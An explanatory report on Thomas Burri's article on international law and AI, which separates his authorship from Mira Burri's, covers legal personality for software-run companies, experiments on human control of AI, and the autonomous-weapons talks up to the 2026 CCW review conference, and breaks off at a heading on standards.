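# Thomas Burri's "International Law and Artificial Intelligence" and Mira Burri's work on data and trade law

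## Who wrote the article and what it argues

Thomas Burri's *International Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is an eighteen-page article in volume 60 of the *German Yearbook of International Law*, which Duncker & Humblot publishes in Berlin. Thomas Burri is a professor of international and European law at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. He makes five arguments about what artificial intelligence means for international law, the rules that bind states in their dealings with one another. The arguments concern automation, the legal status of AI systems, autonomous weapons, human control and technical standards.

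Mira Burri, a professor at the University of Lucerne, did not write the article. She works on digital trade law, which covers online commerce and data that crosses borders. She and Thomas Burri both work at Swiss universities and write about law and digital technology, so a citation that gives only "Burri" can mislead readers.

### Authorship and dates

The publisher's record and the University of St. Gallen's repository both list Thomas Burri as the sole author, and the repository marks the article as refereed. He also lists it among his works on his St. Gallen page. Later works cite it as his, including *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and a *German Law Journal* article, *Does Digitalization Change International Law Structurally* (2023).

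"International Law and Artificial Intelligence" is not among the 49 journal articles and 49 book chapters in the University of Lucerne's *Publications Prof. Dr. Mira Burri*, a list that runs to 2023. Of her four journal articles from 2017, three are about data or digital commerce in trade agreements, and one is about rising economies in the international patent system. In October 2017 she also completed a study for the European Parliament on disruptive technologies and the EU's trade policy. A report she wrote in 2021 has AI in its title, but its subject is cultural diversity policy.

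Thomas Burri joined St. Gallen as an assistant professor in 2011 and became a full professor on 1 August 2026. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Appointment* (2026), he works on the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, and on the law and ethics of intelligent technologies. He had a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2016, and later organised a competition with 100,000 Swiss francs in prize money to test whether the EU's AI legislation is feasible. Two titles on the Lucerne list reflect Mira Burri's best-known subjects. She edited *Big Data and Global Trade Law* (2021), and with a co-author she published a dataset of the digital trade provisions in preferential trade agreements, which are treaties in which two or more states go beyond their World Trade Organization (WTO) commitments.

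Readers may find the article dated 2017, 2018 or 2021. The St. Gallen repository dates it 27 October 2017, but on 22 December 2017 the blog International Law Reporter announced that Thomas Burri had posted the paper and described it as forthcoming in the Yearbook. The October date therefore probably belongs to the manuscript on SSRN, an online archive of working papers to which the repository links, rather than to the printed volume. The publisher, Duncker & Humblot, lists volume 60 under 2018, although it is listed on Thomas Burri's own page as the Yearbook for 2017. The article went online at the publisher on 25 February 2021, according to the publisher's author page for Thomas Burri.

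2017 is the year to use when testing the arguments. Thomas Burri gave a lecture entitled *International law and artificial intelligence* (2017) at the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law in Cambridge on 2 November 2017, six days after the repository date. The opening of the abstract on the blog in December 2017 matches the published version, except that "paper" later became "article" and an s was added to "standardization". He had evidently settled on his five topics by then, though he may have revised the text before it went to print.

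### How states make international law

States mostly make international law themselves, since there is no world parliament to make it for them. They do this through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. A customary rule grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. One example is the immunity of a serving head of state from prosecution in foreign courts. Once a rule exists, each state has to comply with it and put it into effect at home, often through its own legislation.

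The "Geneva process" in Thomas Burri's third argument refers to meetings in Geneva where member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without a person's intervention. The CCW, a treaty from 1980, restricts or prohibits weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately.

Alongside treaty and custom there is soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and standards that influence conduct without binding anyone. In May 2019, for example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, adopted five non-binding principles on AI, covering matters such as transparency and safety. In a later chapter, *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Thomas Burri points out that soft law can still help to interpret an unclear binding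 rule, and that it sometimes gains an authority close to that of binding law. His example is the International Court of Justice's 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but in 2021 judges in a maritime dispute between Mauritius and the Maldives gave this one considerable legal weight.

Thomas Burri also notes in the same chapter that soft international law and ethical principles overlap and that lawyers cannot always tell them apart. Many of the documents on AI come from non-state bodies. Companies have adopted principles for their own products, and professional bodies write technical standards, which are specifications that developers can follow when they build or test a system. The engineers' organisation IEEE and the standards organisation ISO have both worked on AI standards.

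Legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, also recurs in the article. The Global Campus of Human Rights, a network of universities, distinguishes between natural persons, whom the law recognises because they are human, and juridical persons, which are not human. A company is a juridical person and can own property, sign contracts and go to court. States have legal personality in international law, so they can conclude treaties. Legal personality does not depend on having a mind, so a lawyer can ask whether an AI system could have it without first deciding whether the system is conscious or intelligent in the way that people are.

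Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep real, not merely nominal, control over a weapon or another AI system. Suppose an officer has to approve every target that a machine proposes, but has two seconds for each and no information beyond the machine's recommendation. The officer is formally in charge of each attack, but most people would hesitate to call that control. Lawyers have not agreed on how much time, information and power to intervene would be enough. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, still treat the requirement as a matter of debate, and Thomas Burri observes that the eleven guiding principles from the Geneva talks do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

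He also separates control from oversight. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for a law on AI required human oversight of high-risk systems, so that users could monitor a system, interpret its output and decide not to use it. Thomas Burri regards this as largely a procedural duty, whereas the human control under discussion in Geneva is a substantive duty that concerns whether a person actually determines what the weapon does.

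### The five arguments

The headings of the article state its five arguments as conclusions. In order, and in plainer words, they are:

1. International law will not be automated.
2. Artificially intelligent entities with legal personality are emerging, and the law needs a review as they do.
3. The Geneva process will produce a ban on autonomous weapons, but the ban will cover only weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control.
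4. Existing international law has valuable things to teach about what control over AI means and about the limits of delegation, that is, of handing tasks or decisions over to it.
5. "Supersoft law" will govern AI.

None of the five headings concerns data or trade, the subjects on which Mira Burri has published most.

This account of the five arguments is based only on these headings and a four-sentence abstract, which give Thomas Burri's conclusions but not his reasoning. His other writings from the period offer some clues to his reasoning, but the article does not necessarily make the same arguments.

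The second argument is the one with the most evidence. The keywords in the St. Gallen repository include "Corporate Law" and "Companies", which would be odd for an article about weapons and standards alone. A year earlier, Thomas Burri (2016), in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, had described how existing company law could give an AI system a legal "housing". He followed this in July 2017 with *Free Movement of Algorithms*, on whether an AI company from one EU member state could do business in the others. The "entities" in the second heading therefore probably include companies run by software, as well as robots to which a legislature has granted a new status.

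Neither the heading nor the abstract defines "supersoft law", which is Thomas Burri's term. The abstract gives the topic of the fifth argument as "standardisation", which suggests that he meant technical standards and similar documents. These are even further from a treaty than the ordinary soft law that states adopt. He had some first-hand knowledge of such documents because he co-wrote the section on law in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of IEEE ethical guidelines for autonomous systems, as he discloses in his 2022 chapter.

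Thomas Burri writes in the abstract that the arguments together are meant to give an idea of where international law has to adapt to AI and to show what AI governance can borrow from existing international law. He does not assign each argument to one of these purposes, but the second argument, which calls for a review, clearly serves the purpose of adapting the law, and the fourth clearly serves that of borrowing from it.

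### What evidence each argument needs

The five arguments are different kinds of claims, and the same evidence cannot settle all of them. Arguments 1, 3 and 5 are forecasts. Each contains the word "will", and a reader in 2026 can compare them with nine years of events.

The forecasts are not equally easy to check, partly because no heading sets a deadline. A single treaty could prove the weapons forecast right at any time, but a year without one doesn't refute it, since a treaty could still come later. The automation forecast is that international law will not be automated, so one clear case would refute it, but no number of years without such a case could finally prove it. Still, as years pass without either event, the weapons forecast gradually becomes less likely to be right and the automation forecast more likely.

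"Automated" in the heading could refer to software that searches judgments or drafts treaty text for a human lawyer, or to a system whose output itself counts as a court's ruling or a state's consent. The forecast was bold if it meant the first, since lawyers had every reason to adopt tools that save time. It was much safer if it meant the second, because states would have to agree to give up decisions that they guard closely. The heading fits both readings, so anyone judging it has to specify which one they mean.

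The weapons forecast is the most precise of the three, which makes it the easiest to prove wrong. It contains at least three predictions: that states will agree on a ban, that the ban will come from the Geneva process, and that it will cover only weapons beyond meaningful human control. Each could fail separately. For instance, states could negotiate a ban in another forum, or ban a wider class of weapons than Thomas Burri expected.

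The standardisation forecast is ambiguous because of the word "govern". If it means only that standards and guidelines influence developers, few people would have disagreed even in 2017. The forecast is more interesting if it means that supersoft law does most of the governing, with treaties and statutes in a minor role. Testing that claim requires looking at which rules developers follow and what happens to standards once legislatures pass binding laws. A statute that requires companies to be safe but leaves a technical standard to define "safe" is hard to classify, because the duty is hard law and much of its content comes from the standard.

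Argument 2 is mainly a claim about what lawmakers ought to do. It includes the factual claim that AI entities with legal personality are emerging, which one can check by looking for examples. But even many examples would not show that the law needs a review. To show that, a lawyer has to find existing rules that give a bad result when software runs the legal person. Thomas Burri raised one such problem in 2016, when he wrote that an AI system in the form of a company might claim constitutional rights. If problems like this are serious, there is reason to review the law even while such entities are rare, because legislatures can act before they become common.

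Argument 4 is a claim about the content of the law in 2017, so later events can neither confirm nor refute it directly. The evidence for it is in treaties, judgments and legal doctrine. International lawyers have long experience with control. For example, to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does abroad, courts ask how far the state controlled the group. Such tests may not carry over to machines. An armed group consists of people who can understand an order and refuse it, and a test designed for them may not address what is difficult about software. Experiments on how well people supervise AI can show whether a legal standard is realistic, but not whether existing law contains one. Thomas Burri later took up such experiments in a University of St. Gallen project on meaningful human control.

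In 2017 Thomas Burri presented existing law as a source of lessons about control over AI. By 2022, at the end of *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, he was also listing control among the central notions of international law that lawyers should reassess and recalibrate in the light of AI. The two positions are compatible, since law can offer lessons and still need revision. But they make the fourth argument more modest than its heading might suggest, because international law offers a starting point on control, and its own concept of control may have to change.

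## Legal personality and human control: legal analysis and experiments

Thomas Burri's second argument is that the law needs a review as AI entities with legal personality emerge. The idea of a legal "housing" for AI in company law bears directly on this argument. Burri, Shawn Bayern and four co-authors worked the idea out in the summer of 2017, a few months before the article. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), their paper, compared how software could run a company under US, German, Swiss and British law.

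### How to found a company that software runs

The technique comes from Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, and relies on the American limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners, called members, can decide almost everything about how it runs in a private contract, the operating agreement. That contract can tie the company's decisions to a program's output, much as an employment contract can tie a bonus to a formula.

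One of the co-authors' examples is an online storage service with no staff. To set it up, a founder would take five steps:

1. The founder files the formation papers with a US state and becomes the only member of the LLC.
2. The founder and the company enter into an operating agreement.
3. In the agreement they provide that the company will do whatever the storage program determines, such as accepting a customer's payment, renting space from a large provider or returning a file.
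4. The founder transfers any equipment that the program needs to the company.
5. The founder withdraws. The company now has no members, but the agreement still binds it to follow the program.

A customer who then pays for storage has a contract with the company. The company owns the money and can sue a supplier that breaks its contract, and the customer can sue the company. The program determines what the company does, but the company is the legal person and the program has no rights of its own. The program doesn't have to be intelligent, since the agreement would work just as well with simple pricing rules. Lawsuits are a practical difficulty, because a company that fails to answer one loses by default. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

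The fifth step is the legally doubtful one. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days. But Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that both limits are default rules that the operating agreement can replace. A careful founder would write a much longer period into the agreement before withdrawing.

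### The German, Swiss and British versions

In the other three countries that the co-authors studied, it is harder for the people involved to leave.

The GmbH, the German counterpart of the LLC, needs at least one person to found it but can later lose its only member, for example by inheriting its own shares when the owner dies. German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether the resulting *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", can last. Most accept it only for a transitional period before dissolution. One of their main reasons is that a company without members has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that an autonomous system could make them. Even if German courts accepted that reply, a GmbH would still need a human director. Bayern and colleagues conclude that a human member would have to stay on as a chaperone.

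Under Swiss law, a foundation is a fund that its creator dedicates to a particular purpose. It never has members, so it can't end because the last one leaves. But it needs a board of at least three human trustees, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Its purpose must also benefit someone. A storage service for the public would probably qualify, but a system that ran only to keep itself running might not. The trustees could defer to the program, but they would risk personal liability for its decisions.

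A British company needs at least one human director, so the co-authors turned to the limited liability partnership (LLP), which needs no board. An LLP must have two members, but both can be companies. In the safer version, the two companies remain members and agree that the LLP will act as the program determines. In the bolder version, they withdraw simultaneously, which leaves nobody to hold liable, whereas a sole remaining member who carries on for more than six months becomes personally liable. The empty LLP would be fragile because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off for missing its filing duties, since it would have no members to authenticate its accounts.

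The Swiss foundation is probably the most durable of the three, but it gives the software the least independence. The empty British LLP gives the software the most independence, as long as no creditor or registrar intervenes.

### Would an American court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, attacked the American version in a series of blog posts in 2017 and an article in the *Nevada Law Journal* in 2019. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he argues that a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Even if a literal reading of the statute allows the result, he expects courts to reject it as absurd because the law exists to order human affairs.

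Bayern answers that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute sets out when a company without members does not dissolve. Virginia even lets an LLC form with no members and sets no default time limit. A dissolved LLC also continues to exist, and can go to court, while someone settles its affairs.

Bayern replies to the charge of absurdity that no court will face the question in the abstract. In his example, an LLC under a robot's control buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out who owns it and object. Bayern asks whether a court should return the house to the seller, who has already been paid, or seize it for the state. He also doubts that the neighbours would have any legal claim.

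Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but his case for a permanent company is weaker. New York's statute lets the agreement set another "period", and a judge could reasonably hold that a period has to end. Dissolution would leave the company only limited time, because a company that is winding up exists to pay its debts and close, and may not be free to take on new customers.

He also describes two alternatives that do not require a company without members. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both. In the other, the founder recruits 1,000 scattered members, requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and pays 20 of them to vote no, so the members can't realistically overrule the program. These alternatives matter more to a regulator than the dispute over the fifth step, because a law requiring every LLC to have a member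 would not stop either one. It might also be enough for one state to allow such arrangements, because American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

### What legislatures have done

Lawmakers have mostly moved away from making AI a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but in 2020 the Parliament called legal personality for AI unnecessary. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would in its original form declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood and bar them from serving as company directors or managers.

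A ban like Utah's does not clearly cover the memberless company, because the state has to recognise only the company, not the program. The Ohio bill comes closer to covering it, because the technique depends on letting software do a manager's work. Some company law, however, has become more permissive. By 2019 Vermont had authorised a type of LLC that can be governed wholly or partly through blockchain technology, meaning shared digital records that can also execute rules automatically.

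Scholars are also cautious about full personality. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, distinguishes instrumental reasons for legal personality, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, from inherent ones, such as moral worth. He finds neither sufficient for AI so far. He thinks existing law can deal with short-term gaps in accountability, though superintelligence might eventually force lawyers to rethink what legal personality is.

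### Does the law need a review?

None of this settles whether the law "must be reviewed", as Thomas Burri wrote in his heading. He and his co-authors were more reserved in the company-law paper, where they declined to say whether software-run companies were desirable. But they identified several rules that such companies would strain, and these rules are the best available evidence for his second argument.

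One problem is whether a company run by software, with no people in it, has constitutional rights. If a state expropriates the company, a court could protect it because it is a legal person like any other. Or the court could reason that companies have rights only because people act through them, so a company without people has none. Bayern and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which the company could claim property rights but not, for instance, free speech in an election campaign.

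Another problem is that the founder is gone, so if the agreement turns out to be unwise, perhaps nobody has the power to change it. In practice, the programmer who maintains the system may be the only person with any influence over it. Company law imposes duties on directors and managers but has few rules about programmers.

Memberless companies also raise an international issue, which may explain why an article on international law discusses company law. A company from one country can often do business in another, so a state that refuses to allow memberless companies at home may still have to decide whether to recognise foreign ones.

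The case for at least some review is therefore good, even though the claim that such entities are emerging is hard to check. LLC operating agreements are private, and Bayern notes that a founder could hide such an arrangement or falsely name a member. A public company register would not show how many companies follow a program.

Software could also gain power in an ordinary company with a full human board. Directors who find a system useful may consult it more and more often, until routine dulls their judgment and they simply approve its recommendations. Company law would still treat the directors as in charge. Thomas Burri's fourth argument centres on the same gap between formal and real control.

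### Lessons from the law of state responsibility

Neither the heading of the fourth argument nor the article's abstract names the rules on control and delegation that Thomas Burri had in mind. The law of state responsibility, which determines when a state is legally responsible for a breach of international law, can illustrate the idea, though this example is not from his article.

A state is legally responsible for the acts of its own organs, including its army. Responsibility is harder to establish when the state works through a formally separate armed group. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping the contras, a rebel force, did not make the United States responsible for their violations. It would have been responsible only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations took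 place.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test, "overall control", in the *Tadić* appeal of 1999. Under this test, a state controls an organised armed group if it supports the group and helps to plan or coordinate its general military activity, even if it does not direct each operation. The International Court of Justice kept the effective control test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide.

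An officer might give an autonomous drone a search area and a type of target and then leave it to attack. Setting the general terms of the mission might count as control under a test modelled on *Tadić*, whereas a test modelled on *Nicaragua* would require the officer to direct the particular strike. Anyone who demands meaningful human control therefore has to specify whether people must control the system's activity as a whole or each use of force.

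The analogy has a serious limit, however, because courts use these tests to decide whose act something was, and a state that lacks control over a group generally escapes responsibility for what the group does. If lawyers applied the same rule to machines, a state could reduce its responsibility by exercising less control over its own weapons. The problem may not arise for a state's armed forces, since the soldiers who deploy a weapon are already acting for the state. Pacholska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues that military AI may cause conceptual difficulties for individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. Her colleague Bérénice Boutin considers state responsibility relatively neglected and, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, examines when a state is responsible for violations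 that involve such systems.

The law is clearer on delegation. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under these articles, a state that empowers a private firm to exercise public authority, for example to run a prison, is responsible for what the firm does in that role, even if the firm exceeds its instructions. By analogy, a state that handed such a task to an AI system would remain responsible for the result.

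That rule does not determine whether a state should reserve some tasks entirely for people. Bayern and colleagues raised this question about driverless buses and automated tax offices. They asked, but did not answer, whether citizens have a right to deal with a human official at some point and whether the law should define essential state tasks that only people may perform.

### Experiments on human control

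With funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation, Thomas Burri's project at the University of St.Gallen tested whether people can exercise meaningful control over AI. In his 2022 talk at the Freie Universität Berlin, *The Human Decision in International Law*, he offered lessons to lawyers who want to do research with computer scientists and behavioural economists.

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) reports the project's main published experiment, which compared how well people predict an AI system with how well they predict another person. Thomas Burri was one of the paper's seven authors. Prediction matters for human control because a supervisor who cannot foresee that a system is about to fail cannot intervene in time.

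The researchers recruited 119 students in Zurich to play lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to bring it down between two flags. Each student practised for 30 rounds, and only 10.5% of the practice landings succeeded. The students then watched recordings of 20 landings by a trained AI agent and 20 by a trained human operator. Each recording stopped after 50 to 75% of the flight, and the student had to predict whether the landing would succeed. Students could earn money for correct predictions. The researchers had matched the recordings so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often, and they told only some of the students whether the AI or the human was flying.

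| Students | Outcome of the landing | Correct predictions, AI | Correct predictions, human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told who was flying | Success | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Told who was flying | Failure | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Not told | Success | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Not told | Failure | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The students predicted the human better than the AI in every comparison, by about nine percentage points overall. Telling them who was flying made no significant difference, so the label "AI" does not explain the gap. The researchers attribute it to flying style. The human tended to steady the craft above the landing pad and then descend, while the AI often came down outside the flags and slid along the ground towards them.

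The result for the AI is even worse than it looks in the table. Since 60% of the recorded landings succeeded, a student who always answered "success" would have been right 60% of the time. With that mix, the table's figures work out to 58 to 59% correct for the AI, slightly below that baseline, and 66 to 68% for the human.

The students also failed to notice the difference, estimating that they had scored about the same for the AI as for the human. Those who had landed more often in practice were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. This casts some doubt on the idea of securing human control by teaching supervisors to do the machine's job, although the experiment did not test training directly, and few of the students had become good at the game.

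Kandul and colleagues conclude that controlling an AI system may be harder than controlling another person, at least where control depends on prediction. That casts doubt on any legal standard that assumes a supervisor can foresee what a system will do. But the experiment involved one game, one AI agent, one human operator and students with no prior experience, so we can't assume the nine-point gap would hold in a military command post. The students only made predictions, without feedback, and could not intervene. About four in ten landings failed, whereas a supervisor of a reliable system may go weeks without seeing a failure.

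An experiment also cannot establish how much predictability the law should demand. The researchers sensibly propose human predictability as a benchmark, but choosing it is a value judgment. A state might accept a less predictable system because it makes fewer mistakes overall, and the researchers say that better performance has to be weighed against lost predictability.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), participants played a game alongside an AI partner in a shared workspace. They rated a partner whose behaviour they could control as more predictable, effective and enjoyable than one whose settings were hidden from them. These ratings are useful to designers, but they are weak evidence of control in the legal sense. The experiment with the Zurich students shows how far people's impressions can differ from their actual ability to predict, so a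 regulator testing a control requirement would also have to measure performance.

If people supervise AI poorly, one response is to rethink who should control whom. Markus Christen, Thomas Burri and two colleagues did this in *"Who is controlling whom?"*, a 2023 opinion paper about security settings such as armed conflict and disaster relief, where people decide quickly and under stress. They described several general arrangements for controlling AI, then considered the reverse, AI controlling humans, and its moral implications.

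Another response is to look for human control over the whole life of a system rather than in one person at one moment. A legal scholar writing for Just Security, an online forum on law and security, treats it as a series of judgments by developers, commanders and operators. On this view, the lunar lander experiment tested only something like the operator's part. If operators are poor at foreseeing failures, that is a reason to place more of the legal duty on the people who design the system and decide where to use it.

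## Three forecasts checked against events: automation, weapons and standards

By December 2026, nine years after Thomas Burri made his forecasts, states had neither automated international law nor agreed to ban autonomous weapons. Standards and voluntary principles for AI had multiplied, but the EU and China had also adopted binding laws.

### Automation

The forecast in the first heading is "International Law Will Not Be Automated". It has held if it covers only the making of international rules and the decisions that bind states, but it has failed if it also covers the everyday work of international lawyers, such as research and drafting, much of which AI now does.

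Thomas Burri probably meant more than the narrow version. In the article, he calls the data of international law "too limited for artificial intelligence to learn to give a sound legal assessment" (quoted in Ashley Deeks, *High-Tech International Law*, 2020). That is a claim about what AI can do, and it was reasonable in 2017. Machine learning systems then usually needed many examples to learn a task, and the International Court of Justice has handled only about 200 cases since 1947.

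Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, disagreed with him and pointed to scholars who were already applying such methods to international economic law. She argued that governments should do the same. In her main example, the United States is about to negotiate an extradition treaty with Russia, which already has 50 such treaties with other states. American lawyers and data scientists could compare the 50 texts, see which terms are common and which unusual, and prepare for Russia's likely requests. A government lawyer could also search thousands of investment treaties, or estimate how an arbitral panel will rule.

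Deeks's case for these tools is partly defensive, since she argues that even lawyers who distrust them must consider that China may use them to gain an advantage. She also thinks that simple tools could help less powerful states catch up, but that advanced ones would probably widen existing gaps in power. She wants machine learning to support human decisions, not to take over treaty-making, so she and Thomas Burri disagree much more about how well AI could analyse the law than about who should decide.

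Thomas Burri has since moved closer to her view. In *Phenomenal International Law, Part 1* (2025), he writes that AI produces briefs, answers complex legal questions and summarises long judgments in a fraction of the time that international lawyers needed. The shortage of data mattered less than he had expected, because large language models learn from enormous amounts of general text and don't need thousands of international judgments. Foreign ministries use these models too. The US State Department, for instance, has given its staff a chatbot, StateChat, for tasks such as drafting and summarising.

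Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI and law, examined the deeper kind of automation in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019). He thought a shift to "automated international law" was unlikely, although AI might help enforce compliance. He was more worried that AI would erode international law by opening legal gaps that are hard to close and by giving powerful states capabilities that weaken their reasons to comply.

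In a later paper, *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (2021), Maas describes three routes to automation. Software could create rules and arbitrate disputes, monitor and enforce the rules, or replace international law with other ways of controlling behaviour. Monitoring is the easiest to imagine. For example, a program could search satellite images for signs of a forbidden weapons test, while people would still decide whether a state had broken a treaty.

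Existing law makes the more radical routes difficult. The Statute of the International Court of Justice requires the UN to elect judges from among "persons of high moral character". Amending the Statute takes the approval of two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties likewise assumes that a state agrees to a treaty through a person who represents it. A program could draft an entire judgment or treaty, but the text would bind nobody until judges or states adopted it.

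Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only on paper, though a human arbitrator still reviews the result before any award. These disputes are commercial, so the AI arbitrator does not count against a forecast about international law.

Customary international law may be easier to automate than courts or treaties. If armed forces or border agencies let software decide how they act, those decisions might in time count as state practice. But custom also requires a belief that the practice is a legal duty, which software cannot supply.

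The forecast has therefore proved correct in its narrow sense, mainly because states and judges have kept the power to decide, but the reason for it that Deeks quotes from the article has not held up.

### Autonomous weapons

Thomas Burri predicted in his third heading that "The Geneva Process Will Result in a Ban on Autonomous Weapons Systems", and that the ban would "Be Limited to Weapons Systems Operating Beyond Meaningful Human Control". A binding CCW protocol that prohibits only those weapons would fulfil the forecast, but voluntary guidelines would not, because they are not a ban.

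The prediction had some historical support. In 1995 the CCW states banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them on the battlefield. But the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) came from talks outside the CCW. CCW states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

The CCW's group of government experts on autonomous weapons first met in November 2017, about two weeks after the article's date in the St. Gallen repository. In 2019 the group adopted its guiding principles. The International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons* quotes one of them, that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles do not bind states or specify how much control a person must have.

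Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft resolution before the full Assembly does. The committee's figures below come from the UN's *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) and two pages by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Assembly's figures come from *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* and the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

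| Year | Committee: for | Committee: against | Committee: abstaining | Full Assembly: for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 164 |

In 2026, 163 states voted in favour in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been high from the start and has hardly changed. But the resolutions call for less than a treaty. The first mainly called for states' views and a report, and the 2025 text asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations.

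The 2023 draft had few opponents, but they included important states. Russia and India voted against it, along with Belarus, Mali and Niger, while China, Iran, Israel and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The American position on military AI has also hardened. The United States voted for a separate resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024 and against it in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation objected that the resolution could lead to global governance of military AI.

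In September 2026 the 128 CCW states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition does not itself prohibit any weapons, and the states left the decision on whether to negotiate rules to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November.

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). By midweek, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But Russia had blocked the opening session in a dispute over the EU's speaking rights, so delegates had to talk informally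 all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR reporting in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposal was weakened. It began as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". In the draft at about 2 a.m., states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

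Under the final decision, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and a group of government experts will report back in 2028. The instrument could be binding or optional. States have not yet agreed on which weapons it would prohibit, or whether it would prohibit any.

Accounts differ somewhat on who resisted binding rules, but all include Russia and the United States. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, adds Israel. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Brazil, Ireland, Austria and Belgium had pushed for rules but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

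*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler 2026) quotes a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry that calls the result "a significant step forward". Løvold considers it a failure. Neither is neutral, since a Swiss ambassador chaired the talks and Løvold works for a fund that favours a treaty. The wording supports Løvold's view more, because the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can veto them again in 2028. But the mandate does at least commit the states to drafting something, which earlier rounds had not achieved.

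Thomas Burri's forecast has so far failed on its central point, because there is no ban. It could still come true after 2028, but a ban from Geneva looks less likely than it did in 2017. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that states in favour of binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. They could follow the Oslo Process, which produced the treaty on cluster munitions. A treaty made that way would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

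He was more accurate about the kind of ban that states would discuss. Guterres's formula of prohibitions and restrictions implies that states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Human control also remains central. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The lunar lander experiment suggests that a person's presence alone would be a poor test of such control.

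Armed forces are using AI-assisted weapons before diplomats have agreed on rules for them. The Straits Times reports their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Each new deployment gives armed forces another reason to resist a ban, much as Maas feared in 2019.

### Standards and voluntary principles

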